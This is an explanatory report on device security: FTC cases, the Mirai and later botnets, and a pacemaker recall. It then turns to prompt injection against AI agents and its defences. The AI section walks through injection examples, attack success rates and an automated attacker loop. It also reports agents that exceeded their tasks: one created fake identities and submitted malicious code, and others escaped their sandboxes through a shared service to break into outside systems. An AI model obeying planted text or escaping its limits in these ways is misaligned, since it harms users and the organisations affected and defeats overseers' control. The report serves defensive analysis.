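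In September 2017 Judge James Donato dismissed three of the FTC's six counts against D-Link, according to *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*, an account by the law firm WilmerHale. He found two too vague about which statements had misled buyers. The third accused D-Link of treating customers unfairly by selling them products likely to harm them, and Donato wrote that the FTC had alleged "a mere possibility of injury at best". The other three, which alleged deception, survived. Donato had suggested that the unfairness count might stand if the FTC tied it to D-Link's advertising, but the FTC did not amend its complaint, according to JD Supra.

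The FTC and D-Link settled in July 2019. D-Link agreed to a security programme that included automatic updates, with outside assessments every two years for ten years. Its lawyers at the Cause of Action Institute stressed that the company paid nothing, that there was no finding of liability or deceptive marketing, and that the order did not restrict what D-Link could say about its products. None of this shows that the advertisements were accurate, because the settlement did not decide that question.

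Tapplock, a Canadian company, sold padlocks that open with a fingerprint or a phone. It advertised them as "Bold. Sturdy. Secure." and, the FTC alleged, as designed to be "unbreakable". According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, security researchers found in June 2018 that some of the locks opened within seconds once the back panel was unscrewed. They also found that a nearby attacker could open any lock over Bluetooth, that a flaw in Tapplock's online service exposed every customer's account, including the lock's exact location, and that owners could not effectively revoke access they had shared.

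Tapplock settled with the FTC in April 2020, and the order runs until May 2040. In the FTC's *In the Matter of Tapplock, Inc*, the company "neither admits nor denies" the allegations. The FTC reported that researchers were able to open the company's locks, but it reported no thefts.

These cases are better evidence about companies' methods than the carmakers' letters to Senator Markey, because the FTC investigated before making its accusations. It alleged that Tapplock never tested whether its locks were secure, and that TRENDnet sent customers' passwords over the internet in readable text, although free software to protect them had existed since 2008. If the allegations are right, the companies failed to take ordinary precautions, and an attacker didn't need unusual skill. But the FTC chose which companies to pursue, so three cases can't show how common such failures were. None of the settlements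 included a fine, and a company risked one only if it later broke the order.

### Mirai and the factory passwords

Counting the devices that criminals have taken over is a better way to find out how many are insecure. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that one operator controls. Operators often use them for flooding attacks, in which thousands of devices send traffic to a website or company until its servers fail.

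The Mirai botnet appeared on 1 August 2016. It searched the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried user names and passwords from a list of 62 pairs, most of them factory settings that owners had never changed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) measured its growth over seven months.

The researchers' main instrument was a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that they watched for incoming traffic. Infected devices searched for new victims at random, so some of their probes arrived there. The researchers could recognise these because every probe carried a number that is normally random but in Mirai's case matched the address it was sent to. Such a match happens by chance about once in 4.3 billion probes, so the team expected 86 accidental matches in all its data, but it recorded 116.2 billion matches.

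The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, but that is not the number of infected devices, because internet companies often give a home a new address. To avoid counting the same camera many times, Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices that were searching at the start of each hour:

| Period | Infected devices at one time |
|---|---|
| First 20 hours | About 65,000 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
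| End of November 2016 | 600,000, briefly |
| End of February 2017 | About 100,000 |

Better factory passwords would have prevented most of the infections counted in September, but they would not have protected the home routers that caused the later peak. On 26 November a new version of Mirai began to exploit a flaw in those routers, and the total number of infections roughly doubled. The total fell again after the German phone company Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers, which it could do quickly because they accepted automatic updates.

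Mirai's operators used these weak machines against well-defended targets. On 21 September 2016 they hit Krebs on Security, a journalist's website about cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. A month later another group of operators attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. The researchers think the attackers were probably aiming at gaming services and disrupted the other sites by accident.

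The study is also relevant to the D-Link case because it shows that criminals were using D-Link devices at around the time the FTC filed its complaint, which alleged no actual harm to consumers. On one of the five channels through which the team examined infected devices, 38 percent of the responses came from D-Link products. The study doesn't show that the attackers got in through the flaws the FTC had listed, and the team could identify the type or maker of the device for only about a third of all responses. Most of the visible damage was also to the websites the botnet attacked, whereas the FTC's case concerned risks to D-Link's customers.

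### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Many recent botnets also earn money from the same devices by renting them out as "residential proxies", which make customers' traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Some customers use the proxies for fraud, and others use them to copy websites that block automated visitors.

| Botnet | Reported size | Who counted, and when |
|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | More than 1 million | Human Security, early 2025 |
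| BADBOX 2.0 | More than 10 million | Google and its partners, July 2025 |
| Kimwolf | 1.8 million | QiAnXin XLab, December 2025 |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad together | More than 3 million | US Justice Department, March 2026 |
| XCPE | More than 1.3 million | Google, November 2026 |

The two figures for BADBOX 2.0 show how rough such counts are. heise online's *Badbox 2.0* reports the security firm's lower number, and Claremont Graduate University's *BADBOX 2.0 Case Study* (2025) gives the higher one, from when Google sued. The botnet may have grown, or investigators may have found more of it. Estimates for Kimwolf are closer together. XLab's figure, reported by The Hacker News (2025), was a minimum, and by January Krebs on Security (2026) put the botnet at more than 2 million devices. These totals are not directly comparable with Mirai's 600,000, which counts devices active in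 a single hour.

The strength of the attacks is easier to compare. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the largest at about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the 2016 attack on the website Krebs on Security. Faster home internet lines explain part of the increase. Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars, and some received demands for money.

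Many of the newer devices were insecure from the start. On 2 November 2026 Google announced that it and other companies had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of TV boxes. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malicious software itself and sold criminals access to its customers' boxes. With Ruter's electric bus, it was only a possibility that the maker might misuse its own link to the product, but Videostrong apparently did so with more than a million boxes.

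Police and companies have had some success against the operators. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, reported that American, Canadian and German authorities acted in March 2026 against the people and servers behind Kimwolf and three other botnets, and that the FBI and Google took down the NetNut proxy network in July. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) says that the March operation ended Kimwolf and that the record-breaking attacks slowed. But more than 20 smaller botnets now compete for the same devices, and the number of devices taking part in flooding attacks on a given day rose over the past year from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Nokia helped with the operation and sells protection against such attacks, so it has reasons to praise the result and to describe a growing threat.

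*Mirai and Its Heirs*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a similar pattern. Only 9 percent of the known servers that controlled Aisuru were still active after the March operation, but within four months the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the operation. Volunteers submit these reports, so the increase could partly reflect more reporting. The number of devices exposing the maintenance function that Kimwolf used to spread also dropped after the operation, then returned to nearly its level of a year earlier.

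Arresting a botnet's operator leaves the TV boxes infected. Filtering by internet companies may do more in the short term, much as Sprint's network block protected Jeeps that had not yet received new software. Nokia reports that when one Latin American provider began blocking botnet operators' commands in May 2026, its customers' outgoing attack traffic immediately fell by about a terabit per second, although the devices stayed infected.

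### A pacemaker that needed new software

Patients cannot throw away a heart implant the way they could an infected TV box, and repairing the implant carries its own risk.

On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that pacemakers and defibrillators made by the American company St. Jude Medical had serious security flaws. MedSec, a small security company, did the research. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, and MedSec was to receive part of any profit. St. Jude called the report "false and misleading" and sued for defamation two weeks later.

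The company had some grounds for complaint. Researchers at the University of Michigan examined one of the most alarming demonstrations, a supposed crash of an implant, and found that the error messages could mean only that the device was not connected to a heart. Publishing before the manufacturer had a fix also frightened patients who could do nothing about it.

The denial still went too far. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, confirmed vulnerabilities in the bedside transmitter that reads St. Jude's implants and sends the data to doctors. The health-care company Abbott, which had bought St. Jude by then, began repairing the transmitters over the internet. In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because someone nearby with the right equipment could have changed their settings or drained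 their batteries. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by such an attack.

"Recall" did not mean that surgeons would remove the implants. Patients went to a clinic, where staff held a device over the chest and installed new software in about three minutes, while the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode. From its experience with earlier updates, Abbott estimated how often something would go wrong. The last column multiplies its rates by the number of American patients, as if every one of them had been updated:

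| Problem during the update | Estimated rate | Expected cases in 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker goes back to its old software | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

A doctor therefore had to weigh the small, known risk of the update against the risk of an attack, which nobody could estimate. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at their next regular visit, and suggested that people who depended on their pacemaker for every heartbeat have it installed where staff could provide temporary pacing. Declining the update could be sensible. For household devices, the usual advice to install every update at once is nearly always right.

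The absence of known harm is modest evidence that attacks were rare. An attacker had to be near the patient and had little to gain, but a doctor who sees an implant fail may have no reason to suspect an attack. The evidence about the company's statement is clearer. St. Jude rejected the whole report within a day, before it could have examined the claims thoroughly, and a year later its new owner was changing the software in the implants.

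### Why insecure devices keep selling

A shopper can compare the price and picture quality of two cameras but not how secure their software is, because both boxes say "secure" and both cameras work. The company that spent more on security has to charge more for a difference its customers can't see, so it tends to lose sales to the one that spent less. The FTC said in its complaint against TRENDnet that buyers had "little, if any, reason to know" of the risk.

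TRENDnet's own figures suggest that publicity doesn't reliably correct this. The company's camera revenue rose from $5.28 million in 2011 to $7.4 million in 2012, the year its customers' nurseries appeared in the news. Revenue might have grown more without the breach.

Botnets pose a second problem that better-informed shoppers would not solve, because the owner of a hijacked camera usually loses very little. On the day of the first big attack on Krebs on Security, devices in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam made up about 41 percent of Mirai's infections, while half of the targets over the whole study were in the United States. A camera buyer in Colombia has no reason to pay extra to protect an American website. Economists call harm that falls on somebody outside the sale an externality, and the usual remedies are rules or liability. There are exceptions, such as Mirai's attack on Deutsche Telekom's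 routers, which cut off more than 900,000 of the company's own customers and gave them a strong interest in a repair.

The proxy business gives manufacturers another reason to sell insecure devices. Nokia reports that customers pay up to $95 to use one American home's internet address for two weeks, and that a streaming box with a backdoor costs about $30. The manufacturer would receive only part of that rent, but a few weeks of access could still bring in more than the profit on the box, so it could afford to sell the box at a loss. Nokia attributes much of the demand to AI companies collecting training data from websites that try to block them.

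Responsibility is also spread along the supply chain, as it was in cars. Chip makers supply software with their chips, and device makers build on it without always checking what it contains. Censys found that more than 500,000 machines on the internet were still running Boa, a small web server that its developers abandoned in 2005. An owner usually can't replace such a component, because the device accepts only complete updates signed by its maker. If the maker has stopped issuing updates, the owner has to buy a new device to get rid of the component.

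### Rules for new devices

In 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues recommended random default passwords and automatic updates, and warned that devices would pose a growing risk once their makers stopped supporting them. Governments have since turned parts of this advice into law.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UK product security rules | In force since 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a published date until which the maker will supply security updates |
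| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Partly applies; most duties start on 11 December 2027 | Since 11 September 2026, makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are using. Later, secure design and free security updates, normally for at least five years |
| US law of 2020 | In force | Security standards for connected devices that the federal government buys |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary | A label for products that meet set standards |

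The British rules are short and easy to check. They address the weakness that Mirai first used, and a seller that breaks them can be fined up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. On updates, however, they require a maker only to state how long it will provide them, and that period can be brief. The European act is much more demanding, because a maker will have to look for flaws in every component of its product, including software from a chip supplier, and repair them for years. Both sets of rules also place duties on importers, which matters when the manufacturer is an unknown company abroad.

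The American label is meant to address the first economic problem by letting shoppers tell more secure products from less secure ones. It can't do much about the second, because it relies on buyers to care about attacks on other people. The scheme has also had trouble getting started. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it, withdrew in December 2025. American rules for medical devices are stricter. Since 2023, makers of new connected medical devices have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities before they can sell the devices.

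There is little evidence yet that any of these measures has reduced the number of hijacked devices. No published study seems to have compared infections in Britain before and after April 2024. The worldwide figures from Nokia and Censys have not improved, but they are a poor test of a British law because they mostly reflect devices in other countries and products sold years earlier. Censys reports a gradual decline in the use of Boa, but owners replacing old equipment could explain that as well as any law could.

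The rules also came long after the attacks. Britain banned shared default passwords nearly eight years after Mirai, and by then the operators of the largest botnets were infecting devices in other ways. A unique password would not have protected the buyer of an XCPE box, because the manufacturer had installed the malicious software. To stop such products, customs officers and online marketplaces would have to identify them before they reach a home, but an infected box looks exactly like a clean one.

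## AI agents: what companies promise and what tests and incidents show

An intruder needs a password or a software flaw to take over a camera, but may only need to write something that an AI agent will read to misuse the agent. The companies that sell agents admit this. They promise that the risk is falling and publish test scores to support that, but in the statements below, no company promises an agent that nobody can hijack.

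### How an email can give an agent orders

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread email. In one message, a stranger has written an instruction for any AI assistant to end its summary with a pancake recipe. The agent writes the summary and adds the recipe, even though the stranger never had access to the user's account.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an email, web page or document that an agent reads, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the rules its developer set.

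The weakness comes from how large language models, the AI models inside these agents, process text. They write by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one stretch of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C warns web developers not to mistake this for a problem they already know how to fix.

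SQL injection, the website flaw that Basu and Staron found spreading in car software, can be prevented completely. Developers can send the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data, but this only makes the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

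The pancake recipe did no harm because the agent was only writing a summary, but an agent with more tools can do more damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply.

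Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says browser agents are especially exposed to attack. Any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry instructions, and an agent that follows them can fill in forms, download files and visit other sites.

### What the companies promised

| Date | Company and product | Progress claimed | Limit admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic, pilot of Claude for Chrome | Safeguards halved the success rate of test attacks | Some vulnerabilities needed fixing before general release |
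| October 2025 | OpenAI, launch of Atlas | Systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly | The problem was unsolved |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, wider release of Claude for Chrome | About 1 percent of test attacks succeeded against its best model | "No browser agent is immune" |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, update to Atlas | OpenAI was finding new kinds of attack before outsiders used them | The problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" |
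| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-Red | Its latest models had outgrown the common tests | Existing ways of finding flaws could not keep up |
| 2026 | Anthropic, advice to users of Claude in Chrome | Classifiers guard the agent | The product "still carries inherent risks" |

The boldest of these companies' statements is a goal. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it wanted people to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". The same post includes a demonstration of the agent resigning from its user's job. For the present, OpenAI claimed only that its work could "materially" reduce the risk. Even this would be hard for outsiders to check, because they would need to know how many real attacks occur and how many succeed.

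When OpenAI launched Atlas two months earlier, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, listed protections that, according to Fortune (2025), included a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user alert on sensitive sites. Within days, people on social media were posting successful attacks on Atlas, including one that worked through the clipboard.

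Google and Microsoft also described ways to reduce the risk, not end it. Microsoft's *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (July 2025) described marking outside text so the model can recognize it, scanning for attacks, and limiting the damage when both measures fail. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) described adding a second model that checks the agent's planned actions without reading the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly.

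In the NCSC post, the most pessimistic of the group, David C told buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and suggested that language models may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. Websites suffered about a decade of break-ins through SQL injection before developers learned better habits, and he thinks a similar wave may follow if companies build AI into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

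OpenAI's admission got more attention because OpenAI was selling the product. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts called such risks "a feature not a bug". The phrase fits because customers want an agent that can read a message and act on it, and attackers exploit that ability.

The same conflict appears in the companies' advice to users. OpenAI recommends logging the agent out of accounts it doesn't need, checking each confirmation request, and avoiding broad instructions such as telling the agent to review the inbox and do whatever is necessary. This is sensible, but broad instructions would save a busy person the most time. Confirmation requests protect only users who read them, and someone who approves twenty harmless actions a day may not look closely at the next one.

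Since December 2025 the companies have become more confident about their test results, but they have not withdrawn their warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models had "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, meaning their scores were too high for the tests to distinguish good models from better ones. Anthropic still calls prompt injection the biggest risk for AI tools that use browsers. It has offered Claude in Chrome to many more customers since the pilot, though the product was still in beta when Anthropic wrote this warning.

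### What a success rate counts

Companies report test results in announcements and in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. To interpret this rate, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the product's safeguards were running, and whether the attack was adaptive, meaning that its designer knew the defence and shaped the attack to defeat it.

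For its November 2025 announcement, Anthropic ran four models as browser agents against an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
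| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Opus 4.5 resisted hidden commands better than the older models even without safeguards, but the largest improvement came from the new safeguards. These include classifiers, which are programs that scan everything the agent reads for such commands.

The original safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Sonnet 4 by less than a quarter in this test. They had looked much better in the pilot, where eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that they cut the success rate from 23.6 to 11.2 percent, and from 35.7 percent to zero for a group of browser-specific attacks. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but defences often look best against the attacks their designers had in mind.

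Anthropic wrote that even a 1 percent success rate is a "meaningful risk". Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. At Opus 4.5's rate of 1.4 percent, that chance is about 76 percent.

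The real figure for Opus 4.5 could be very different, because Anthropic counted successful attacks, not environments in which at least one attack succeeded. Each figure in its chart comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which would be 22 to 32 environments if the attacker used all 100 attempts in each. A rate of 1.4 percent means roughly 31 to 45 successes. They could all have come from one badly protected environment, or every environment could have had at least one.

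Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports the results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

The simple formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, does not fit these results. It predicts that a 17.8 percent chance of a break-in would grow to 98 percent after 20 attempts. The actual figure was lower, probably because some test scenarios were easy for the attacker while in others all 200 attempts failed. The formula overstates the chance of a break-in when scenarios differ in this way, but it can also understate it when an attacker learns from failed attempts.

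The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a single score for it would have been misleading. Companies that use it to write code face very different risks from companies that let it operate office computers.

An attacker can also target many people's agents at once. If he plants a text where 10,000 agents will read it and each has a 1 percent chance of obeying, he can expect about 100 successes. The actual number varies more when the agents tend to respond alike, though the average stays the same. Agents that run the same model with the same safeguards may nearly all resist a given text or nearly all obey it, which would make an attack on them resemble a fleet-wide attack on cars.

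### Results from the 2026 models

Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's review of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gives a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks in coding tests, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09 percent. In February, the rate for Opus 4.6 had been zero, so either the attacks had become stronger or Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6. Stronger attacks seem more likely, but the scores alone can't confirm this. Comparisons are safest between models in the same system card.

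OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's robustness scores as 99.99 percent against direct attacks and 97.13 percent against indirect ones. Cross considers the gap between them the most important result for agents, because agents constantly read material from strangers. If the second score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 2.87 percent succeeded, and an attacker would need about 24 independent attempts for an even chance of getting through.

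People can also read the same system card in opposite ways. Anthropic says in its summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection test run by the outside company Gray Swan. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks, and that the card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline.

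Both accounts can be accurate, because a model may do better on one test and worse on another. In Anthropic's own summary, Mythos 5 did better than one earlier model and worse than another on coding and computer-use safety. Readers who saw only the Gray Swan result would have missed this. Similarly, people dropped the qualification from Ford's 2013 statement as they repeated it, though here the qualification remained in the document for anyone who read far enough.

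The rates for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol describe models that their makers have since updated, and the rates for the newest models may differ. Anthropic has released versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card for version 5.2 on 11 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared six days later.

### Attackers who know the defence

When a model scores near the maximum on a security test, either the model has become very secure or the test has become too easy. OpenAI concluded that it needed harder tests and built GPT-Red, a model that looks for weaknesses in other models. It trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing.

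A study from October 2025 had given good reason to distrust easy tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers tailored attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

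The earlier tests had mostly used attacks written before the defence existed, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and then design an attack against it. David C makes the related point that filters that block known phrases can't cover the endless ways to reword an instruction. Given the study's results, the burden of proof is on any company that reports a low rate of successful attacks without describing the attacker it tested against, though they don't show that every later defence is equally weak.

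OpenAI's work on Atlas in December 2025 was an attempt to supply a capable attacker of its own. The company trained a language model to find injections by trial and error:

1. The attacking model proposes a text to plant.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on that text, then returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise its text, and may repeat this several times before settling on a final version.
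4. Training reinforces the strategies that worked.

OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked on it. The company expects to stay ahead of outside attackers because its own can see the agent's reasoning, which the public can't see. OpenAI's attacker led agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that the company's human testers had missed. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't judge how much safer Atlas became.

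Anthropic had written a month earlier that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two companies were describing different automated attackers. It is still a reason to use both human researchers and automated attackers, since an automated attacker can make thousands of attempts overnight and a person may think of an attack that the automated attacker's training never rewarded.

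Most of these results come from companies testing their own products. *Agents of Chaos*, an academic project, stress-tested agents in various ways, including impersonation and planted text. Its eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, modified files, used computing resources without limit and passed on damaging claims to other agents. Like the car demonstrations, these cases can't show how often an ordinary user would run into these problems.

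### Limiting what an agent can do

David C proposes assuming that some injections will succeed. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into doing for him what he lacks the power to do himself. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model can always be confused, so its designers should use conventional software to restrict what it can do.

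Under one simple rule, which he takes from a discussion between two developers on X, an agent reading somebody's text should have no more power than that person. A stranger who sends an email can't open the recipient's files or make payments from their accounts, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to either. OpenAI's logged-out mode is a crude version of this rule, because an agent without access to the user's accounts can't misuse them.

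CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is more precise. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which David C lists among the first major publications on this approach. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Monday's minutes to the address in Anna's latest email:

1. One model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program: find Anna's email, extract the address, find the minutes, send them.
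2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it send or delete anything.
3. Conventional software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the minutes, it checks a fixed rule, for example that they may go only to people who attended the meeting. If the address breaks the rule, the software stops or asks the user.

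An attacker who planted text in Anna's email could still make the second model extract the wrong address, so the third step is necessary. But he couldn't add a new action to the program, such as sending a resignation letter. The protection also doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. As with formal verification, though, the guarantee is only as good as the rules people write, and a careless rule would let the minutes go to the wrong person.

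An agent with this protection completes somewhat fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks such as managing email, banking and booking travel, CaMeL completed 77 percent with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. For a company that handles confidential documents, that would often be a reasonable tradeoff.

Some tasks are harder for CaMeL than the average suggests. If the user asks the agent to do whatever Anna's email requests, the first model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. CaMeL also can't guarantee that a summary is accurate, since planted text may still influence what the second model writes. The pancake recipe could therefore appear in the summary, but only as text.

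Guarantees are possible for an agent whose plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted, as in CaMeL. OpenAI was selling an agent for the whole web, which has to decide what to do next from the page it is reading. This difference helps explain why OpenAI said that prompt injection makes firm guarantees "challenging", even though CaMeL offers some. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, later set out different designs for different kinds of task, which suggests that developers will have to decide how much freedom each agent needs.

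David C also recommends monitoring. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a series of failed actions may reveal one early. Good monitoring would make the repeated-attempt calculation less alarming, because an attacker who needs 100 attempts may be stopped before making them all. It helps much less against someone who perfects the injection on his own copy of the agent and then sends it only once.

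### Hijacked agents and agents that went wrong by themselves

The best-known case in a major product is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Using indirect prompt injection, an outsider could have obtained an organisation's data without any user clicking on anything. Cross describes what an attacker could have done, not a confirmed theft.

The early attacks on Atlas were also demonstrations. *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classified the weakness in Atlas as a "hazard" because no specific harm had been reported. At that point, two months after the launch, few people had used the agent for long.

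Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The average implies that some breaches have happened, but without the number of cases, readers can't tell how common they are or whether a few large losses account for most of the average.

Hijackings may also be hard to recognise. The agent acts through the user's account, so the records may look as if the user forwarded the file or sent the message. Investigators would need the text the agent read as well as the action it took, which is why David C suggests that companies consider storing a model's full inputs and outputs.

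In other cases from 2026, no outsider hijacked the agent. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four other cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. A perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented any of these four.

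## Which lessons from cars and devices apply to AI agents

Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) argue in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* that makers of connected devices added security too late, and that this led to the Mirai botnet. They warn that builders of AI-driven robots, drones and vehicles could repeat the mistake with machines that can hurt people. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) expresses more doubt about borrowing from cars, because car security standards assume that parts behave predictably, and AI agents do not.

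### Separation has to move outside the model

In principle, a carmaker can keep brake commands off the network the radio uses, but a language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of text. For that reason, David C thinks developers can't fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

Processors also let an operating system separate data from instructions by marking a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so an attacker who gets data into memory can't simply run it as a program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and elsewhere, finds no equivalent for language models. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data.

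The paper therefore recommends treating the model as an operating system treats a program it doesn't trust. Conventional software outside the model would hold the rules and check every action before it happens. In its helicopter trial, DARPA similarly assumed that the camera's software couldn't be trusted.

The researchers examined eleven attacks on real AI products and found that in each case information could flow where it should not. In one, text planted in a web page or document got into ChatGPT's saved memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. A rule outside the model could have kept strangers' text out of the saved memories or stopped the app from contacting an unknown server.

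Such barriers can fail in the same way as a car's gateway. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, it was testing agents in separate sandboxes, restricted environments meant to keep them off the open internet. The sandboxes shared a service that fetched the software packages the agents needed. The agents used this service to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outsider directed them, and OpenAI had disabled some of the models' own safeguards for the tests.

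*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that OpenAI's barrier was incomplete, not that barriers are useless. Miller drew a similar conclusion from the Jeep's gateway. Unlike a brake controller, though, a capable agent may look for a way around its restrictions whenever they block its task, so its sandbox has to withstand the agent as well as outsiders.

Cars may also lose some of the separation they have. UC Santa Cruz describes research in which misleading text on a sign or elsewhere in the surroundings could steer AI systems that use cameras. A gateway would not block the resulting command, because it would come from the car's own driving computer. The research suggests that some self-driving cars may be vulnerable, but it doesn't show that the attack works on any robotaxi now in service.

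### Limited connection and limited permission

Brad Templeton's "disconnected car" would accept a few standard commands from one server and discard everything else. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a short list of permissions. This works for phone apps because the developer of a torch app knows in advance that it will never need the user's contacts. But an agent may book a flight and then file an expense claim, and a list long enough to cover everything it might have to do gives little protection.

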